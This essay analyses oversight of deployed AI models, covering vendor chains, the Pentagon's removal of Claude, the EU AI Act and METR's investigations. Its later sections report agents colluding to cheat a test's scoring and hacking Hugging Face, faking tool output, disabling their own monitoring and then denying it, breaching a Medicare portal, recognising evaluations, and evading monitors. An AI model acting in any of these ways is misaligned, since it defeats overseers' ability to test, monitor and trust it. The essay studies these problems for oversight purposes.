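The most direct route is the developer's interface. The deployer's software sends each request to the developer's computers, which return an answer. The developer can usually monitor this traffic and can also cut it off. Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost access without warning to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The cutoff disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form (Davis, Martin and Moon, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, 2026).

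A cloud company can also host the model and sell access to it. The US government began using OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud while replacing Claude, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

Many organisations get a model inside a product they bought for another reason. Palantir's Maven, which militaries use for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Organisations can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own machines.

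The table gives the typical position, although contracts vary.

| Route | Who can see its use | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Developer and deployer | Developer | Either |
| Cloud reseller | Deployer, perhaps the reseller; often not the developer | Developer, through new versions that the reseller offers | Any of the three |
| Vendor's product | Vendor; the deployer sees only the results | Vendor, by choosing another model; developer, by updating it | Vendor or its suppliers; the deployer may have to give up the whole product |
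| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A developer can therefore set rules for a model without knowing whether anyone follows them. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the US defence department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But the department used Claude through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

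### A benefits office and its vendor

Suppose a city benefits office uses case software from a vendor that rents a model through a cloud company. When a caseworker opens a claim, the software sends the claimant's documents to the model. The model returns a summary and sometimes a warning of undeclared income. The office has a contract with the vendor but none with the cloud company or the model's developer.

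One weekend the vendor switches to a cheaper model. The screens look the same, but the office now gets 120 warnings per 1,000 claims instead of 80. The office cannot tell from these totals whether the new model finds more undeclared income or just raises more false alarms.

If the vendor has kept its logs, it can run 1,000 old claims through the new model and compare the answers with those the old model gave at the time:

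| | New model warns | New model does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Old model warned | 70 | 10 |
| Old model did not warn | 50 | 870 |

To compare the two models, staff need to check only the 60 claims on which the models disagree. Suppose 15 of the 50 new warnings are right, and so are 8 of the 10 warnings that the new model dropped. The new model then finds 7 more cases of undeclared income than the old one, but raises 33 more false alarms. The office can decide whether that is acceptable. The test works even if the developer has retired the old model.

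The summaries are harder to check. If the new model leaves out a claimant's disabled child, the summary may still look complete, and the caseworker may never open the original letter. Nobody then records the error, so it won't appear in any log of outcomes. The comparison above also misses any mistake that both models make.

### Do the older cases carry over?

Oversight methods from older systems may not transfer to frontier models, partly because the older systems mostly had a single job. Upstart's model predicted default and early repayment, so its monitor could compare alternatives on one error score. A benefits office might use the same frontier model to summarise claims, draft letters and translate for claimants, and good results on one task would be little evidence of how well it did the others. Many of these tasks also have no later outcome, such as a loan being repaid, to show whether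 the model was right.

Responsibility is also split among more organisations. In Michigan, the agency and the company that built MiDAS disagreed about who was responsible for its rules. The benefits office would deal with a vendor, a cloud company and a developer, any of which could blame another. Auditors have little experience with such chains. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They searched for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and found 58 relevant documents, about two thirds of which proposed a method without applying an existing one.

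However, some parts of oversight are easier than they were with earlier systems. Software that calls a model can record every request and answer, whereas the Barcelona employment agency had no record of the candidates its searches left out. Even a basic log can be revealing. In Michigan, one showed that MiDAS was closing fraud cases within seconds.

But a log of the model's answers does not explain what people did with them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes details that a system records automatically from those that a person has to enter, such as the reason for an action. The benefits office's log would contain the warning, but not why the caseworker believed it. Asking caseworkers to write down their reasons could help, though some would resist. The paper's survey of 100 practitioners found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping imposed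 for accountability. The logs would also contain claimants' bank statements, making them risky to keep and awkward to give to an auditor.

Another advantage is that the vendor can update the software centrally. If 50 offices use it, one update can fix a fault at all of them overnight, but a bad update spreads just as quickly. If each office summarizes 1,000 claims a week and the new model omits something important from 1% of the summaries, 500 summaries will be faulty by the end of the first week. Correcting the model stops new errors but does not reopen those claims.

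AI can also do some of the auditing. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension used a language model to identify hostile posts in people's feeds, which would have been impractical by hand. A model could compare thousands of summaries with the original documents and list those that seem to leave something out. It might miss the same things as the model that wrote the summaries, so people would still need to read a random sample.

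On balance, the older cases are a better guide to how organisations respond to oversight than to how auditors should measure a frontier model. Auditors now lack a recorded right answer to check the model's output against, which is a serious new problem. But Sweden's benefits agency kept its data from reporters, and Michigan resisted reopening old cases, for reasons that had little to do with the kind of software they used.

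### A deadline for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which directed agencies to add minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including systems already in use. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*.

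The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance and had to disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memorandum also required them to "safely discontinue" AI that did not comply, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* reports.

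The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what the news site learned that month from 28 agencies and their public inventories of AI uses:

| What happened | Examples |
|---|---|
| Documented safeguards | Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses |
| Withdrew a use | Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment; the State Department retired one that had been in a pilot |
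| Decided a use was not high-impact | The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency for a records system |
| Left gaps | NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Posted no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but FedScoop does not report how many.

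The decision on Copilot shows how poorly general-purpose models fit this kind of rule. An assistant that drafts emails is not high-impact, but it might become so if an official used it to summarise evidence in a safety investigation. The Energy Department may therefore have been right about how its staff used the tools, but the decision also exempted the tools from the safeguards, much as employers in New York could avoid the hiring law by deciding that it did not cover their software.

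This gives some support to prediction 4, that organisations will usually pass the tests they agree to whether or not people benefit, although the prediction was about developers and this evidence is about deployers. The few known withdrawals are consistent with prediction 5, that organisations are less likely to switch off models they depend on, but they are weak evidence because the agencies did not report how much their staff had relied on the withdrawn tools.

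None of the listed safeguards is a look-back review, and an appeal process helps only people who know they have something to appeal. The lack of a look-back review fits prediction 6, that most past decisions will stand.

The memorandum counts against prediction 7, that outside checks will shrink when their political backing ends. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept many of the risk practices the Biden administration introduced in March 2024. But agencies largely carry out these checks on themselves, and Anex-Ries was concerned that some agencies were still struggling after two years.

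### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

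According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, feared that the software could fail or refuse a request during an operation when no other supplier was available. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for threats such as sabotage.

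The deadline for removing Claude moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) recounts:

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Chief information officer, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Chief information officer, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

Replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Finding every use of Claude was also difficult, because software companies often build on one another's products and a contractor might not know that an application relied on it. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and report what they found by 1 August.

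The department signed agreements with seven other AI companies on 1 May (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two thirds of the transition by June. On 10 September, Michael said that the transition was about 90% complete, with the rest due by the end of the month, and that Palantir's Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that some users preferred the replacements, but he had a clear interest in saying so.

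### Two courts, one result

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had applied it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had originally suggested that Anthropic might be able to access models already running on military systems, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

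The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Anthropic had said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. It concluded that the law covered this risk even if Anthropic had good intentions.

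Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former US officials of both parties supported a rehearing, arguing that the ruling threatened every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

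The litigation had little effect on the removal itself. Even Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, and most of the removal was complete by the time the appeals court ruled.

The removal weakens prediction 5, because the department had built Claude into important military systems and still replaced most of it in under seven months. Under the terms of the prediction, a shutdown within weeks or without a replacement would have been strong contrary evidence, and neither happened. But the removal suggests that organisations depend more on having a capable model than on having a particular one.

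Some deployers may not manage this, for two reasons. First, the president and the head of the department ordered the removal over contract terms, not because an audit had found a fault. Second, some military uses of AI were fairly simple. One official told Vincent that staff could not build agents or connect a model to their inboxes on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. A company whose agents already work across its email and databases would have more to rebuild.

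The case gives mixed support to prediction 2, that developers will decide what outsiders see and that many deployers will be unable to check their models. The department controlled the information about how it used Claude, and the developer did not have it. But the case strongly supports the second half of the prediction. The department could not determine for itself whether Claude was safe from sabotage, so its argument to Lin depended on whether it trusted Anthropic. Some contractors could not even tell whether they were using Claude.

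The appeals court's reasoning supports prediction 3, that models will change before anyone can apply findings about them. If a military customer cannot keep using an old version, an audit that found no problems with that version soon becomes much less useful.

### Models that no developer can recall

A widely used open-weight model could be even harder to remove than Claude was. The Pentagon had trouble finding every use of Claude, even though it could give orders to its own staff and contractors. Nobody has a list of all the companies that have downloaded an open-weight model, and the developer cannot switch off their copies.

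A company that has fine-tuned its copy of the model on its own data would also have to fine-tune and test the replacement. This reasoning fits prediction 5, but a record of an actual removal would be stronger evidence.

Downloaded models are an exception to prediction 3. A file on a company's own server doesn't change unless the company changes it, so an auditor's findings can stay valid for as long as the company keeps that copy and uses it in the same way. The company is also safe from a sudden cutoff like Belo's. But the developer can't update every copy centrally, so a fix reaches only those who install it.

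### The EU's rules for existing systems

The EU's AI Act has separate transition rules for models and for the systems built on them. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to begin in August of that year. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets benefits or credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Already on the market | When it must comply |
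|---|---|
| General-purpose model released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system in place before the new duties start | Only if its design changes significantly after that |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Act's outright bans, for example on some kinds of social scoring, have no such exemption and already apply to old and new systems.

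The postponement also gives vendors more time to release systems that will count as existing ones. This is consistent with prediction 7, though here the legal backing weakened before the checks had begun. The long period for public authorities fits prediction 5, since lawmakers gave agencies years to adapt their systems instead of requiring agencies to stop using them. Agencies also have those years to become more dependent on the systems. As prediction 6 would suggest, the transition rules do not require anyone to re-examine decisions made in the meantime.

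The date for the invented benefits office depends on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. Davis and colleagues note that it remains unclear when a company that builds a model into its own system has modified it enough to trigger legal duties. If a new model counts, frequent updates would bring systems under the law sooner, even though they also make audits go out of date. If it does not, the office's software must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender could keep putting new models into an old system and remain exempt indefinitely.

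## Outside checks on frontier models after release

The EU's transition rules give many existing AI systems years to comply, and in the meantime most outside checks on frontier models depend on what developers allow. Outsiders face fewer restrictions when they test a model after release. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that people who tested a released model independently could publish without its approval. People who tested a model for OpenAI before release needed approval to publish, and OpenAI had the final say over what its own safety documents included.

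Testing a released model shows only how it answers the tester. To learn what it has done for other users or inside the company that built it, an outsider needs the company's records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got such records from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### Two investigations by METR

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood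 researcher. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it.

The second investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. With staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
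| Time | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Evidence supplied | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and staffing figures, about 15 interviews |
| Not examined | Other dates, OpenAI's safeguards, the main model itself | Unreleased models at first hand, which METR did not request |
| Redactions | None that mattered, except where METR noted them | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
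| Payment to METR | None | None |

OpenAI and METR had agreed that the first investigation would cover only the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. OpenAI covered the incident in a separate report, which METR did not see before publication. METR also could not question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

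The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had faked the output of a software tool in more than 7% of them. The fakes METR noticed were obvious, and it found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts from that week. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, but that companies should protect the systems that record it as critical security infrastructure. This problem is new for auditors. Michigan's MiDAS, for example, could not falsify its own log. METR also had too little time to read everything by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself accounted for about 5% of the activity.

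### Who decides what the public sees

OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic had the same right in November, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic's earlier terms for METR were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own results. Anthropic kept the authority to require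 some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets METR's readers know that evidence is missing, even though they cannot judge that evidence for themselves. Readers of the Australian Ombudsman's report on Robodebt had no way of knowing that he had dropped his doubts about the scheme's legality from it. METR's readers can also examine the benchmark results. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions. METR's overall conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, also relied on the redacted evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*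 (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details could accelerate the trend METR was worried about. But it could apply to almost any good evidence about AI progress, and Anthropic decides when it does. No court or regulator reviews that decision, whereas the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires such a review for trade secrets in credit scoring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report.

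METR's independence also has limits. METR says it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it does not need developers' fees. But it needs their data, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. So far this has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

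This is mixed evidence on prediction 2, that developers will decide what outsiders see unless a law compels access. Anthropic gave METR more than METR had expected, without a legal order, which counts against the prediction. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, OpenAI restricted the questions, and both controlled what reached the public. The prediction is more accurate about what the public sees than about what a trusted evaluator sees.

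### What the private report said

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close to a factor of 2 Anthropic thought the speedup might be.

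The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after its publication, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed, though Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

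The episode supports prediction 1, that insiders will know about a problem first, although Anthropic's own staff were uncertain. It also supports prediction 3, that models will change before anyone can apply findings about them. METR published its verdict on the July models about 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old rate, it would have made as much progress in those weeks as it previously made in more than seven months.

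### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

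The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how they communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was their job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing a legitimate job. Judging between them would require knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. OpenAI's work with METR also produced public findings. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood colleague looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. But if employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they will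 probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn which records to request. That would make it harder for insiders' knowledge to reach outsiders, which is consistent with prediction 1.

### When incidents become public

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more recent ones, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

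Few companies in the older cases were this open about their own failures. But OpenAI decides what to publish, and a list of incidents does not show how common they are. Nineteen incidents in 10,000 agent runs would mean something very different from 19 in 100 million. Complaints about credit reports have the same limitation.

Publication can also come too late to help those affected. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach needs prompt notice, because the portal's owner is best placed to find out whose data the agent reached and warn the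 people affected.

In July METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wanted these investigations to establish the agents' motives and how training had produced them. The August investigation addressed the agents' motives, but its agreed scope excluded how training had produced them.

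The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond what their task required. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

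These disclosures weaken prediction 1. It would be evidence against the prediction if developers regularly disclosed and fixed serious faults before outsiders complained, and OpenAI has at least begun to disclose them. The Medicare case would support the prediction if OpenAI's staff knew about the breach well before September, but the dates alone do not establish that.

### When a model recognises the test

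Auditors assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not they are testing it. That assumption was safe for credit scorecards, which give identical answers the same score no matter who submits them, but it is much less safe for frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

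Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. An auditor gives it 1,000 test tasks:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Violations the auditor sees | Measured rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |

More tests would not help, because the auditor would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Comparisons between models also become unreliable. If one version recognises half the tests and the next recognises 90%, violations will appear to have fallen by four fifths even though the model's behaviour has not improved.

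The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can suspect a test without being sure of it, or be sure and still act the same. Anthropic's own results do not settle the question. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 scored a similar 3.3% while voicing suspicion less often, so suspicion may not explain much of the improvement, although a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

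OpenAI has the same difficulty with its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic tests help, because inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

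### Watching models in use

Continuous monitoring avoids part of this problem because it covers real tasks. The monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. Unlike an annual audit, it can intervene while the agent is working, by blocking an action or calling in a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can catch ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

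Monitoring takes a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare, though. Suppose agents complete a million tasks a week and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will produce about 1,090 alerts, only 8% of them correct. Staff have to review them all quickly to prevent harm. In one incident that OpenAI published, its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, as Rein notes.

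Monitoring may also become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both companies' monitoring systems. The developer usually runs the monitor, which may not cover models that customers use through a cloud reseller or run on their own machines. Outsiders can still test the monitor itself, as METR did, but they need the developer's permission for that too.

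### The model OpenAI held back

A monitor is useful only if someone acts on its findings, and the developer can act fastest. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

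Raji and colleagues saw this advantage in internal audits before launch. The decision counts against prediction 4, that developers will usually pass the tests they agree to whether or not people benefit, because OpenAI failed its own test and gave up a flagship release as a result. One case does not amount to the frequent failures that would refute the prediction, but OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases in general. But a model that recognizes a test could pass it without being any safer in use, which supports the prediction's second half.

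No customers yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra or on the internal model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack. Neither case is therefore much evidence for or against prediction 5, that organisations are less likely to switch off models they depend on.

### What regulators and courts can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models that do not depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains that the Commission can itself evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

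By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may have a defence. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. There is a reasonable case for such an exemption, since developers need to study dangerous behaviour before they release a model. But Hugging Face was not part of the experiment, and OpenAI had never released the main model in the attack. If the exemption applies even then, the Commission could inspect the models people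 use but have little power over a more dangerous one still inside the company.

Enforcement is unlikely to be quick, judging by the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act. The Commission will also need expertise that few organisations have. METR, which says it gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office, still needs developers' cooperation for its other work.

The new powers and the access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR run counter to the trend in prediction 7, that outside checks will shrink when their backing ends. But both arrangements are only months old, and the prediction is about what happens after a law weakens or a company loses interest.

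California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded some questions, including whether the safeguards were adequate. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain evidence on this question that METR never saw. That would fit the exception in prediction 2 for cases where the law compels access. OpenAI could also settle first, in which case the public would learn only what the settlement required the company to disclose.
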